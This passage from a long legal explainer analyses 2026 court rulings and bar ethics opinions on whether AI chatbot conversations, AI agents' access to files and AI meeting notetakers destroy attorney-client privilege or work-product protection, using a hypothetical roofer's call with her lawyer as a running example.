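| *Warner* (federal, Michigan) | Self-represented plaintiff | Work product | Protected, as an alternative to rejecting the demand as late |
| *Morgan* (federal, Colorado) | Self-represented plaintiff | Work product | Protected, but he had to name any tool he used on confidential documents |
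| *Tate* (Texas state court) | Company with lawyers | Work product | Protected, except for some pages |
| *Assini* (New York state court) | Self-represented defendant | Work product | Subpoena to OpenAI blocked |
| *Fontainebleau* (federal, Florida) | Defendant in a civil case | Work product | No blanket protection; the defendant must justify each document |

### How much do the courts disagree?

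All six rulings come from trial courts, so none binds judges elsewhere. They conflict less than their results suggest, because *Heppner* was the only one that decided a claim of attorney-client privilege. Privilege is also easier to waive than work-product protection, and Anthropic and OpenAI were outsiders but not adversaries in these cases. A judge could therefore hold, consistently with both *Heppner* and *Warner*, that a client waived privilege in her lawyer's letter by pasting it into a chatbot, but that her own trial notes in another chat remained protected.

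Lee and colleagues go further and attribute the tension more to differing circumstances than to a split between the courts. They write that all four civil rulings up to June distinguished *Heppner*, but *Warner* could not have done so, because Patti signed it a week before Rakoff issued his opinion. The judges also disagree on at least two points.

Courts disagree about whether material must be prepared at a lawyer's direction to be protected as work product. Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* partly because it was a criminal case, to which the civil rule did not apply. But Rakoff had also considered *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 civil case in his own district in which a magistrate judge protected material that a plaintiff prepared without a lawyer's direction. He wrote that he disagreed with *Shih* because the doctrine's purpose is to protect lawyers' thinking; he did not distinguish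 it as a civil case. Someone in Manhattan who uses a chatbot to prepare for a civil lawsuit therefore can't be sure which view the judge will take.

*Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends Rakoff on this point by noting that a trial judge must follow the federal appeals court above him, which has said for more than twenty years that the doctrine covers material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". This defends the result well in a criminal case, but it doesn't explain why the same limit should apply where the civil rule differs.

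The judges also disagree about whether chatbot users can reasonably expect confidentiality. Rakoff thought that Heppner could not. Dominguez Braswell thought it "entirely reasonable" to expect some, even for users who know that a company stores their words, and Fischer used the same phrase in New York. This disagreement could decide a privilege claim, though it rarely changes the outcome for work product.

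### Should a privacy policy decide what is confidential?

Even people who think Rakoff reached the right result have objected to his use of Anthropic's privacy policy. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree that Heppner's documents were unprotected. If Heppner had searched Google for defence strategies or talked to a knowledgeable friend, neither the printouts nor the conversation would have been privileged. They think Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Heppner was not communicating with a lawyer.

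Curl and Kshirsagar object that the confidentiality ruling's reasoning would also apply to ordinary software. Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal software products have terms similar to Anthropic's. If such terms destroy confidentiality, a client could lose privilege in a letter to her lawyer because she wrote it in an online word processor. Courts have usually avoided this result. Curl and Kshirsagar cite a New Jersey decision, *Stengart*, in which an employee kept her privilege despite her employer's computer policy, and a 2024 federal appeals ruling that Google's terms did not extinguish a user's expectation of privacy in his email.

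They also think that Rakoff described Claude inconsistently. When considering whether Heppner was talking to a lawyer, he said that comparing Claude to other software only weakened the claim, but on confidentiality he wrote as if Heppner had confided in another person. Yet a document uploaded to a legal research service and a question typed into a chatbot may go to the same AI model on the same servers.

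Their alternative is to examine what the client did: whether she prepared the material for her lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether she took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. This test would partly help the roofer. Her call was with her lawyer, and the transcript reveals everything they said, but a judge might decide that forgetting about a notetaker was a failure to take reasonable steps.

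Curl and Kshirsagar are most concerned about clients with little money. By their figures, legal interpreters charge $50 to $150 an hour and forensic accountants $300 to $500. A client who pays a human interpreter to help her talk to her lawyer keeps her privilege, but one who uses an AI translator instead may lose it because of terms she did not read and could not negotiate. Work-product protection would not help her if she wanted advice about a lease or a tax return and no lawsuit was expected.

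Rakoff had a reason to address waiver, which partly answers the charge that he decided too much. His finding that Claude is not a lawyer defeats a claim that the chats themselves were privileged, but it doesn't defeat a claim that they repeated privileged advice from Heppner's real lawyers. He needed some view on waiver to answer that second claim, though he could have given a narrower one or said that the lawyers had not developed the argument.

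Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company serving courts, reject more of the opinion. In *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor* (2026), they argue that telling an outsider waives privilege because the outsider might testify, be forced to produce the information or choose to pass it on. They say Claude can do none of these things, so typing into it isn't disclosure.

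Langan and colleagues reply that a chatbot carries at least one of these risks. Anthropic's January 2026 policy lets it train on users' conversations unless they opt out. Researchers have repeatedly extracted passages of training data from language models, including substantial parts of books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a later model might reproduce a distinctive confession for a stranger. Langan and colleagues add that chatbots generate new responses, which a storage service does not, and that some remember earlier sessions.

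They call the risk of reproduction theoretical, which seems right because the roofer's admission would appear only once in the training data, while a well-known book probably appears many times. The argument also doesn't apply to users who have opted out of training. It supports asking how a particular product handles a particular user's data, which is closer to Curl and Kshirsagar's approach than to a rule that every chatbot counts as a third party.

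The next dispute will probably involve business accounts. A company whose contract forbids the provider to train on its data or share it could accept all of Rakoff's reasoning about the privacy policy and argue that its own terms are the opposite. No court had ruled on that argument when Haynes Boone wrote about *Tate*. If it succeeds, the privilege will depend partly on which subscription a client can afford.

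### A new privilege for AI conversations?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has urged lawmakers to give conversations with an AI their own legal protection. His proposal goes well beyond that of Curl and Kshirsagar, who want clients to keep the existing privilege when they use AI to deal with a lawyer. A law like the one Altman proposes might have protected Heppner's chats even though no lawyer took part in them.

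The law professor Ira Robbins opposed the idea in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), the source of Rakoff's phrase about a trusting human relationship. The passage Rakoff quoted bases attorney-client privilege on a relationship with a licensed professional "who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to ...". Unlike a lawyer, a chatbot has no licence that can be revoked for betraying a client. A legislature could impose duties and penalties on the company that runs the chatbot, but that would create a new system of regulation rather than extend the old privilege.

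The candour argument in *Upjohn* doesn't clearly support a new privilege either. Dominguez Braswell cited research showing that people already tell chatbots sensitive things, often without understanding what happens to the information. She took this as a reason to respect their privacy. The research also suggests that a privilege would deprive courts of evidence without making users much more candid, at least until they hear about cases like Heppner's and become more careful.

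In February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and Altman in California. In December a federal judge there ordered the killer's ChatGPT conversations made public over the defendants' objections (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). The dispute was about secrecy, not privilege, but a broad AI privilege without suitable exceptions might have kept the conversations from the families altogether, and it would have helped the company they are suing.

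Federal judges could create such a privilege under Rule 501 without waiting for Congress, but none of the rulings described here attempts it.

### When an AI agent can open the other side's files

Litigants also receive confidential documents from their opponents, usually under a protective order. A litigant who gives these documents to an AI may violate that order even if their own notes remain protected.

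In *Morgan*, V2X asked which AI tool Morgan was using because it feared that he had uploaded its confidential records. He refused to say, arguing that his choice of tool would reveal his strategy. Judge Dominguez Braswell found that he had not explained how it would do so, and that he appeared to have given confidential information to some AI system. She gave him ten days to name any platform he had used with that information.

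Dominguez Braswell also added a clause to the protective order. Neither side may "input, upload, or submit" confidential information to an AI tool unless a contract forbids the provider from training on it or sharing it beyond what the service requires. The contract must also let the user delete the information, and the user must keep written proof of these terms. She acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap AI tools and puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. She left Morgan free to use AI on anything that isn't confidential and warned both sides not to label too much as confidential.

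The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas has put AI into its standard form for protective orders. Its *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* tell parties to discuss whether either of them intends to give confidential information to an AI tool, and offer an optional clause. Under that clause, anyone who "submits" such information must use the tool in a secure environment and ensure that they can delete the information when the case ends and that nobody unauthorised can see it or the results. According to Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery*, an earlier Kansas order, in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, restricted the use of publicly accessible AI tools for discovery material more broadly.

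In March 2026, Airbnb and Alan Tillman, a self-represented defendant in a trademark case, adopted a stricter version of the form clause. It required a party who "intends to submit" confidential information to an AI tool to "first certify in writing" that each safeguard was in place. According to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026), Airbnb then handed over marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert's report, and emailed Tillman to remind him of the steps he had to take before "uploading" anything to an AI tool. He agreed to comply.

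Tillman kept the documents in a folder on his hard drive. He had given Codex, an OpenAI agent that works on files on the user's computer, permission to open that folder when it helped him with the case. He never certified anything. When Airbnb's lawyers questioned him under oath in July, he said that "Nothing has been uploaded" but acknowledged that AI had examined the expert's report.

On 2 December 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that Tillman had violated the order. She had told the parties in September that she could not see, "under any read of the English language", how giving Codex access to the documents was not submitting them. Tillman asked her to rewrite the clause so that it covered an AI program's intentional selection, retrieval, indexing or review of a document, even one that stayed on the user's computer. She declined, noting that his own definition would cover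 what he had done.

Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move that material to where his AI tools can't access it. She also ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case or to strike the filings he had used AI to write. He can still ask the district judge to review his objections to her order.

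The distinction Tillman relied on makes little technical sense for most agents. If the AI model runs on a company's servers, the agent has to send it a document's text for analysis, wherever the original file is stored. Wieland's September remark treats access itself as submission, so a litigant might break a similar clause by leaving documents in a folder that an agent could open but never did. She did not need to decide whether access alone is enough, because Tillman's agent did review Airbnb's files. The clause also refers to any "AI tool", which could include a model that runs entirely on the user's own computer, though the safeguards would be much easier to guarantee in that case.

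People who upload documents to a chatbot decide about each one, but people who give an agent standing access to a folder decide only once, and the permission covers whatever they save there later. Under a clause like Airbnb's, a litigant using such an agent would have to certify the safeguards before the first confidential file arrives, or keep confidential files somewhere the agent can't reach.

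Honest certification may also be difficult. Tillman said that he could delete his own folder and the saved results, but that he "cannot independently certify" what happened in OpenAI's retention and backup systems. Most customers of AI providers are in the same position. Dominguez Braswell's clause is easier to satisfy truthfully because it requires a contractual right to deletion, which a customer can check by reading the contract.

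Wieland was interpreting the word "submit" in one protective order and did not rule on privilege, but the foreman's lawyer could still use her reasoning. He would argue that if giving an agent access to a folder submits its contents, then the roofer disclosed years of her lawyer's letters when she connected her email to an agent. The roofer could reply that a protective order is meant to control where an opponent's documents go, whereas waiver depends on whether she treated her own lawyer's letters as confidential.

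## Does an AI listener in the meeting waive attorney-client privilege?

If the foreman sues and his lawyer demands the transcript of the roofer's call, the judge will probably find no ruling directly on point. When the law firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel reviewed the cases in June 2026, courts had "not yet squarely addressed" whether an AI notetaker's presence waives privilege, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings*. No court appears to have done so since. Crowell & Moring's tracker, whose latest entry is from 21 October, lists four rulings on AI and privilege, none involving a notetaker in a lawyer-client meeting. But the tracker omits *Tate* and *Assini*, so it could lack others too.

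The chatbot rulings only partly fill the gap. Heppner's claim failed mainly because he was talking to Claude and not to a lawyer. The roofer was talking to her lawyer about a threatened lawsuit, so she clearly meets two of the three requirements for privilege. The third, confidentiality, would be the whole dispute in a notetaker case, but for Rakoff it was only an extra reason to reject a claim that had already failed. *Warner* and *Morgan* concerned work-product protection, which is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege.

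The roofer could still put herself in Heppner's position. Some notetakers include a chatbot that answers questions about the transcript after a meeting. If she asks it how strong the foreman's claim is, she is consulting software without her lawyer, and a judge who agreed with Rakoff could order her to hand over that exchange even if the call itself stayed privileged.

### Who else can be present

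A conversation with a lawyer is ordinarily not privileged if the client knowingly lets an outsider listen. If the roofer had invited a friend onto the call for moral support, the foreman's lawyer could probably ask both of them what the roofer said.

One federal appeals court has applied this rule to a recording machine. Several jewellery-store robbers who had agreed to testify against the others had talked to their lawyers in prison, knowing that the prison was recording them. The remaining defendants wanted the tapes. Judge Richard Arnold (2003), in *United States of America v. Michael Hatcher*, held that the recorder was "the functional equivalent of the presence of a third party" and that the conversations were not privileged. Another judge on the panel, Kermit Bye, disagreed that taping alone was enough. Prisons often exempt calls to lawyers from recording, and nobody had established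 whether this one did.

*Hatcher* is the foreman's best precedent, but the roofer can distinguish it because it matters a good deal who holds the recording. Everyone in the prison conversations knew about the recorder, and it belonged to the government that was prosecuting them. When a lawyer records a client on his own dictaphone, both of them also know about the recording, but courts don't treat that as bringing in a third party.

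Courts make an exception for people who help the lawyer. The leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), concerned an accountant at a law firm. When a grand jury asked about his dealings with one of the firm's clients, Kovel refused to answer some of the questions, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. Judge Henry Friendly set the sentence aside and sent the case back because the record did not show how the client had come to talk to Kovel instead of a lawyer.

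Friendly compared an accountant to an interpreter. An interpreter in the room doesn't end the privilege when a client and lawyer speak different languages, and accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers. The helper must be "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the consultation, but it doesn't matter whether the lawyer or the client hired the helper. There is no privilege if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's, or talks to the accountant first and consults a lawyer later.

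Courts have since read *Kovel* narrowly. In *United States v. Ackert*, the same appeals court said the exception covers someone who clarifies communications between client and lawyer, but refused to extend it to an investment banker who had given a company's lawyer information the company didn't have. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, once assumed for the sake of argument that it would adopt *Kovel* and still found the documents in dispute unprivileged.

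The interpreter comparison suits most notetakers badly, because they don't clarify anything, but it suits AI interpreters very well. However, Sidley Austin's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don’t Match* (2026) points out that many live-translation tools transcribe speech before translating it, so a client who needs one may create a transcript without realising it.

An ordinary notetaker fits better with a different passage in *Kovel*. Friendly observed that few lawyers could work without secretaries, file clerks, telephone operators and messengers, and that the privilege has to include them. A notetaker does the work of a stenographer, but the comparison weakens if the notetaker's provider keeps a copy of the conversation and uses it to improve a product.

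### From eavesdroppers to precautions

The roofer didn't knowingly invite anyone, so older cases about eavesdroppers are relevant. In *Hoy v. Morris* (1859), the highest court in Massachusetts let a bystander testify about the parts of a client's conversation with a lawyer that he had overheard. John Henry Wigmore, the best-known American scholar of evidence law, defended this rule by arguing that clients can choose where and how loudly they talk.

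Hidden microphones made it hard to defend the old rule that an eavesdropper could testify about a privileged conversation. The committee that drafted the 1972 list of privileges wrote that increasingly sophisticated eavesdropping called for abandoning that rule. Congress rejected the list, but many states adopted something similar. Most courts now ask whether the client reasonably believed the conversation was private and took sensible precautions to keep it so.

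Clients can still lose the privilege through carelessness. In *Suburban Sew 'N Sweep v. Swiss-Bernina* (1981), sewing-machine dealers who were suing a supplier searched its rubbish and found drafts of letters to its lawyer. A federal judge in Illinois held that the privilege didn't protect the drafts, because the supplier could have destroyed them before throwing them away. The foreman's lawyer would say that forgetting about a notetaker is much the same kind of carelessness.

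Rule 502(b), the federal rule on accidental disclosure, also preserves privilege only if the holder took reasonable precautions and reacted promptly, but it doesn't cover the upload of the roofer's call to her notetaker's provider.

But it could cover a later mistake. Suppose the foreman sues in federal court and demands the company's records, and the roofer's side hands over two hundred notetaker transcripts that all look like sales calls, but one is of the call with her lawyer. Under Rule 502(b), the judge would look at how carefully her side had screened the files. According to the official note to the rule, relevant factors include the number of documents, the time available and the use of screening software. Under the note, a party needn't recheck everything it has produced but must follow up obvious signs of a mistake. The parties can avoid most of this argument by asking the judge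 for an order under Rule 502(d), which can provide that disclosures connected with the case don't waive privilege.

A judge might apply the same reasoning to the original upload. The recap the notetaker emails could then hurt the roofer, because it is an obvious sign that the call was recorded. She looks careful if she reads it that afternoon and phones her lawyer, but she will struggle to show that she acted promptly if it sits in her inbox for six months.

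### Email, cloud storage and the employer's laptop

The roofer's most useful precedents are about email. Marina Stengart, a manager at a home-care company in New Jersey, wrote to her lawyer on a company laptop through her personal, password-protected Yahoo account. Without her knowledge, the browser saved copies of the pages on the hard drive. After she left and sued for discrimination, the company's lawyers had the drive copied and then read the emails. In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the emails were still privileged. The company's policy on computer use was unclear about personal accounts and gave no warning that the laptop stored their contents. The court added that even a clear policy could not entitle an employer to read an employee's emails to her lawyer in a personal, password-protected account.

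Stengart and the roofer both lost control of their words because software copied them automatically. Unlike Stengart, the roofer installed the software herself and knew what it was for.

Other courts have been less willing to protect employees who used their employer's email system. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court refused to protect messages that an employee had sent to her lawyer from her work account, after the company had warned staff that it might inspect their email. The judges compared this to consulting a lawyer in the employer's conference room, in a loud voice, with the door open. Following *Asia Global Crossing*, a 2005 bankruptcy case, many courts ask whether the company bans personal use of its computers, whether it monitors them, whether outsiders have a right of access, and whether the employee knew about the policy. These questions would have made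 it harder for the foreman to claim privilege too if he had called his own lawyer from a company laptop while the company's notetaker was running.

Some states have partly settled this question by statute. In California, a privileged communication doesn't lose its protection solely because people involved in delivering, facilitating or storing it electronically may have access to its content. New York's statute covers people "necessary for the delivery or facilitation" of the communication and doesn't mention storage. A notetaker's provider fits the California wording better, because people can hold a call without a notetaker. Neither statute would help the roofer if the foreman sued over unpaid overtime under federal law, because federal judges would apply federal privilege rules.

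### Stenographer or stranger?

The best argument for treating the notetaker as a mere tool is that it resembles the video platform. The roofer's voice had to pass through one company's servers to reach her lawyer, and nobody suggests that this makes a video call unprivileged. The notetaker sent the same sounds through another company's servers and turned them into text. If that counts as disclosure to a third party, saving a lawyer's letter to a cloud drive might too. Quinn Emanuel's *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026) finds a common principle in *Heppner*, *Warner* and *Morgan*, that protection follows "the legal mind wielding" the tool. Here the minds belong to a lawyer and his client, who were having the kind of conversation the privilege exists to protect.

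The law firm Babst Calland takes the opposite view, that AI meeting assistants "introduce a third party into conversations". The strongest argument for this view applies even if nobody at the provider listens. Speakers need a telephone company to carry their call, but a notetaker's provider keeps their words after the call ends and, under many consumer plans, may use them to train its own models. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that a federal court in California has let wiretapping claims against Otter proceed on a similar theory. Potomac Law's *AI Legal Analysis May Be Subject to Disclosure* warns that a court could apply Rakoff's reasoning to clients whose notetakers automatically join calls with their lawyers, if the provider might train on the content or can't promise to store it confidentially.

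I expect the provider's rights over the content to matter most, because they distinguish a company that works only for the speakers from one that also works for itself. Judges may still disagree about whether a right the provider never used should count. The argument that the AI listener is only a tool is much stronger for a product whose contract forbids training and sharing than for a free one.

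It also matters who turned on the notetaker. The privilege belongs to the client, so her decision to let in an outsider hurts her more than a decision by her lawyer or a guest. A lawyer who chooses the tool can argue that its provider is his agent, and Rakoff's remark about a client who uses Claude at a lawyer's direction gives that argument some support. The lawyer's presence alone isn't enough, and JD Supra's *Pause Before You Prompt* tells clients not to assume that it makes an AI recording privileged.

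If a notetaker's transcript has gone to the wrong people, a judge may not need to decide what the notetaker is. A lawyer at Jackson Lewis describes a leak much like Waninger's, in which talk at the end of a call reached everyone on the invitation, including someone who had missed the call. If that talk had been legal advice and a recipient was an outsider, an opponent could argue ordinary waiver. Sending it to employees who didn't need the advice would also weaken a company's claim of privilege.

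### One call, five listeners

The table gives the likely result if the roofer has the same conversation with her lawyer but a different AI listener captures it. The predictions are based on the older cases, and a single appellate ruling could change several of them.

| AI listener | Is the call still privileged? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The law firm's contracted notetaker | Very probably | High |
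| The client's consumer notetaker | Could go either way | Low |
| A guest's forgotten bot | Probably, if someone acts quickly | Moderate |
| A smart speaker that wakes by accident | Very probably | High |
| A wearable that someone else has hidden | Almost certainly | Very high |

With the firm's notetaker, the lawyer has told the roofer about the recording, and the lawyer's contract with the provider bars it from training on the recording or sharing it. The provider is in much the same position as the outside typing services that law firms have used for decades. The foreman would have to read *Hatcher* as covering any recorder that both speakers know about, including the dictaphone.

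The roofer's own consumer notetaker is the hard case. If she forgot it was running, she can cite *Stengart* and say she believed the call was private. The foreman will answer that she set the software to start automatically and accepted its terms. I think her argument is slightly better, particularly if she had opted out of training. If she switched it on deliberately that morning, knowing the provider could use the recording, the foreman probably has the better argument.

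Suppose the lawyer asks the roofer's outside accountant to join for ten minutes and explain the payroll. The accountant leaves, but her bot stays and later emails her the whole transcript. *Kovel* should protect the first ten minutes, since the accountant was there to help the lawyer understand the figures. Nobody chose to share the rest with her, but the bot's name was on the screen the whole time, and neither the lawyer nor the client noticed it. They should ask the accountant to stop reading, restrict access to the transcript and find out whether anyone else received it.

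A smart speaker in the roofer's kitchen might mistake a phrase for its wake word and upload a few seconds of the call. She didn't intend to disclose anything, and few opponents would pay to litigate over such a short recording. Her position would be worse if the speaker had interrupted earlier calls with her lawyer and she had left it plugged in.

In the last variant, a supervisor who sides with the foreman hides a recording pendant in the roofer's office. The old eavesdropper rule might have let him testify, but under the modern rule the roofer keeps the privilege because she had no reason to suspect a recorder. The federal Wiretap Act also provides that a privileged communication stays privileged when someone intercepts it. McGuireWoods quotes a New York ruling on spousal privilege in which the court found no case of a couple losing the privilege through outside access that one spouse didn't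 know about. That case involved emails on a company server, so it applies here only by analogy.

The privilege doesn't undo the harm if the supervisor plays the recording to the foreman, who then learns exactly what to ask the roofer about the timesheets. She has to answer truthfully because the facts were never privileged. If the roofer is wearing the pendant herself, she is in the same position as a client with a consumer notetaker.

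### What a word-for-word record changes

Before AI notetakers, the roofer's lawyer might have left the call with a page of notes about dates, hours and possible defences. Now there is a transcript of everything they said, including the jokes and the theories they dropped after two minutes.

A Delaware case shows how a court can use such a record. In *ATG Capital v. Lane*, decided on 28 August 2026, an investor had tried to replace every director of a public company, and the board had rejected its nominations. Sidley Austin reports that the court had both the official minutes and AI transcripts of the same meetings. According to the minutes, the directors adopted one defensive measure to protect stockholders. In the transcript, the chairman called it "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position." Both sides had offered the transcripts as evidence, and the court cited them when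 it assessed the directors' motives. It ruled for the investor, though the transcripts did not decide the case.

Doug Raymond, a corporate lawyer, says in ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* that minutes should be accurate and have "the emphasis that the board would like". An opponent would call that a good reason to ask for the transcript. But Sidley Austin fairly points out that people in meetings raise hypotheticals and argue positions they don't hold, and that these can look like settled opinions years later.

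*ATG* was not a privilege case. When a lawyer is in the meeting, a full transcript also makes it harder to settle how much of the conversation is privileged. Suppose the roofer spends half the call asking her lawyer whether she should bid for a school contract. Ordinary business advice isn't privileged, even from a lawyer. The lawyer's handwritten notes might have left that discussion out, but the transcript includes it, and a judge may have to decide which passages the foreman can see. Federal appeals courts disagree about the test for conversations that mix legal and business advice. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose. The District of Columbia Circuit has asked whether it was one of the significant purposes. The foreman's lawyer can use a time-stamped transcript to argue about the purpose of the call minute by minute.

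Mislabelled speakers can also affect a privilege claim. In a company meeting, the general counsel's advice could appear under the sales director's name and look like ordinary business talk. Perkins Coie warns that nobody may notice such errors until a lawsuit, when it is too late to correct the transcript.

A full transcript also makes waiver more damaging. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, many courts have held that voluntarily disclosing one privileged communication waives privilege in others on the same subject. Some courts limit this when the disclosure happened outside court. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a client whose lawyer had published a book about his case waived privilege only in what the book revealed. That limit protects a lot when someone has disclosed only a paragraph of notes. If the roofer's full transcript were disclosed, the limit would protect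 her other calls with her lawyer, but not much of this one.

A client's exact words also matter because the privilege doesn't cover a request for help in committing a future crime or fraud. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), which concerned tapes of Church of Scientology meetings with lawyers, the Supreme Court held that a judge may review such recordings privately if there is enough evidence to suspect that this exception applies. The exception doesn't apply to the roofer's admission about shortening the timesheets, because it concerns past conduct. But if she then asked how to alter the originals before the foreman's lawyer saw them, the transcript would contain her question, while her lawyer's notes might record only that they discussed the timesheets.

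## What do bar ethics opinions require of lawyers?

Apart from any question of privilege, the authorities that license the roofer's lawyer can ask whether he took reasonable care to protect what his client told him, even if no court ever sees the transcript. Lawyers often learn what reasonable care means for a new technology from bar associations' ethics opinions, which have covered email, smart speakers, chatbots and, since December 2025, AI notetakers.

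### What an ethics opinion can settle

An ethics opinion is a bar association committee's answer to a question about the rules of professional conduct. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, publishes model rules, and each state adopts its own version. The ABA's committee interprets the model rules, while state and city committees interpret their own state's version. Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, a plain-English guide to one opinion, points out that these opinions are advisory. They may persuade a court or disciplinary board but don't bind it. A lawyer who ignores one hasn't necessarily broken a rule but will find it harder to defend himself if something goes wrong.

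Opinions about AI listeners rely on a few duties. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes understanding the technology a lawyer uses. Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions, and Rule 1.6 requires reasonable efforts to keep client information confidential. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make lawyers responsible for supervising colleagues, staff and outside contractors. Rule 8.4(c) forbids dishonesty and deceit, so secret recording can be an ethical problem even where it is legal.

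Judges decide privilege under evidence law, so bar ethics opinions don't settle it. When the New York City Bar Association's ethics committee wrote about AI recordings, it expressly declined to consider whether a court would admit one as evidence. An opinion could still affect a privilege dispute indirectly. If a judge asks whether the roofer's side took sensible precautions, her lawyer will want to show that he followed the bar's advice. The foreman's lawyer could cite the same advice to argue that everyone had fair warning about notetakers.

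### The ABA on email, smart speakers and generative AI

In Formal Opinion 477R (2017), the ABA's committee told lawyers to decide how to protect client information sent over the internet by judging each situation on its facts, including how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak is, and how much a safeguard would interfere with the legal work. It declined to prescribe particular security measures. An ordinary email is fine for arranging the roofer's next appointment, but her admission about the timesheets may call for something more secure.

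ABA Formal Opinion 498, the 2021 guidance on working remotely, tells lawyers to disable the listening function of smart speakers and virtual assistants while they discuss client matters, unless the technology is helping with the legal work. This is easy to follow for a smart speaker at home, but an AI notetaker falls within the exception because it helps with the legal work, so lawyers have to decide which helpful devices are safe enough to leave on. The opinion also calls recording a client without consent inadvisable.

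Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024, gives a fuller answer. Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, a packet of materials for lawyers, contains the opinion. The committee was most worried about what it called self-learning tools, which absorb what users type and may reveal it to someone else later. The danger exists even if only one firm uses the tool, because a colleague working for another client might receive the roofer's information in an answer and pass it on without realising where it came from.

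The committee therefore required lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting information about her case into such a tool. The lawyer has to explain why he wants to use the tool, how it would help, what kinds of information it would receive, and how other people might use that information against the client. A standard clause in the engagement letter, the contract a client signs when she hires a lawyer, isn't enough. A lawyer who uses the tool only to generate ideas, without entering client information, doesn't need consent.

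Opinion 512 leaves some doubt about whether lawyers need informed consent to use tools that don't learn from their users. Its discussion of confidentiality ties the consent requirement to self-learning tools, but its discussion of communication mentions the requirement for any generative AI tool that receives client information. On the first reading, a firm could use a notetaker without informed consent if the provider's contract forbids training. On the second, it would need consent for almost every client call, because nearly everything a client says about her case is information relating to the representation.

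Whichever reading is right, the committee expected lawyers to read a tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or to consult someone who has. Drawing on earlier opinions about cloud storage and outsourcing, it also told them to find out whether the provider keeps client information after the service ends and whether the provider claims any rights over that information. The provider should have an enforceable duty to keep the information confidential and to notify the lawyer of a data breach or a legal demand for it. Without that notice, the roofer's lawyer might not learn of a subpoena to the notetaker's provider in time to object.

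### New York City's opinion on recording clients

The City Bar's committee addressed AI notetakers directly in Formal Opinion 2025-6, released on 22 December 2025, according to the National Law Review. That article's heading calls it a "State Bar Opinion", and MyShingle's *NYSBA Weighs In on AI Call Recording* (2025), a post on a blog for solo lawyers, credits it to the New York State Bar Association, which is a separate organisation.

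The committee concluded that lawyers must tell clients and get their consent whenever an AI system records a call. New York law generally lets one participant record a conversation secretly, but the committee held lawyers to a higher standard because of their duty of loyalty and the rule against deceit. It relied on a 2003 opinion in which it had barred lawyers from routinely taping conversations in secret. People choose their words more carefully when they know someone is making a verbatim record, and some would prefer not to speak at all. Secret taping denies them that choice and lets the lawyer produce the tape only when it helps him.

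Under Opinion 2025-6, a lawyer needs a client's consent before using software to take notes on a call, because the software first makes a recording and a transcript. Consent is necessary even if the firm deletes both, because the client would otherwise speak without knowing that anyone was capturing her exact words. The committee compared an undisclosed notetaker to a stenographer silently typing on the line, or a team of associates taking notes while the client thinks she is talking to one lawyer. Clients expect lawyers to take notes and write up important calls, and the committee saw no reason to treat the software's finished summary differently from a lawyer's own memo.

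The lawyer should ask for consent each time unless the meeting platform itself gives clear notice that it is recording. He can also address recording in the engagement letter. A client who sees a recording banner and stays on the call knows that software is recording her, but the banner doesn't inform her that the provider may train on what she says. A lawyer following both opinions would still have to give her the explanation that the ABA's committee requires for self-learning tools.

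The committee told lawyers that, even with consent, they should decide whether a recording would help or hurt the particular client. If she is later accused of wrongdoing and wants to argue that she relied on her lawyer's advice, a recording could prove what the advice was. But her own careless remarks could also become evidence of fraudulent intent, and a transcript can make a lawyer's off-the-cuff suggestion look like considered advice. The committee also thought some calls so important that failing to document them could breach the duty of competence.

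A lawyer who does record needs to know where the provider stores the data and for how long, whether an opponent could obtain it, whether the provider trains on it, and whether the lawyer can have it deleted. If the firm promises not to keep recordings, it should tell its clients and follow that policy strictly. Lawyers also need to know how to switch off automatic recording on platforms such as Zoom and Teams. The committee suggested deleting accidental recordings with the client's permission. The roofer's lawyer would first have to consider whether she must preserve the recording as evidence.

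The committee also told lawyers to check a transcript or summary soon after the call if anyone might rely on it later. Some notetakers add legal analysis or suggest next steps, and the lawyer has to verify those too. All this checking takes up some of the time a notetaker saves. The ABA's Opinion 512 requires less for contract summaries. A lawyer who had tested a tool on a sample and found its summaries accurate wouldn't necessarily have to check every contract by hand. That shortcut suits contracts better than calls, because the lawyer can still consult the contracts if a question arises, whereas a provider may discard a call's audio once it has a transcript.

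### Opponents, witnesses and other non-clients

Opinion 2025-6 covers only conversations between lawyers and their clients. On 5 August 2026, the committee issued the New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2*, which covers recording people who are not clients. A lawyer who has permission may use AI to record, transcribe and summarise these conversations, according to Law360's *NYCBA Cautions Against Recording Nonclient Calls*, but the committee warned that doing so is not always wise.

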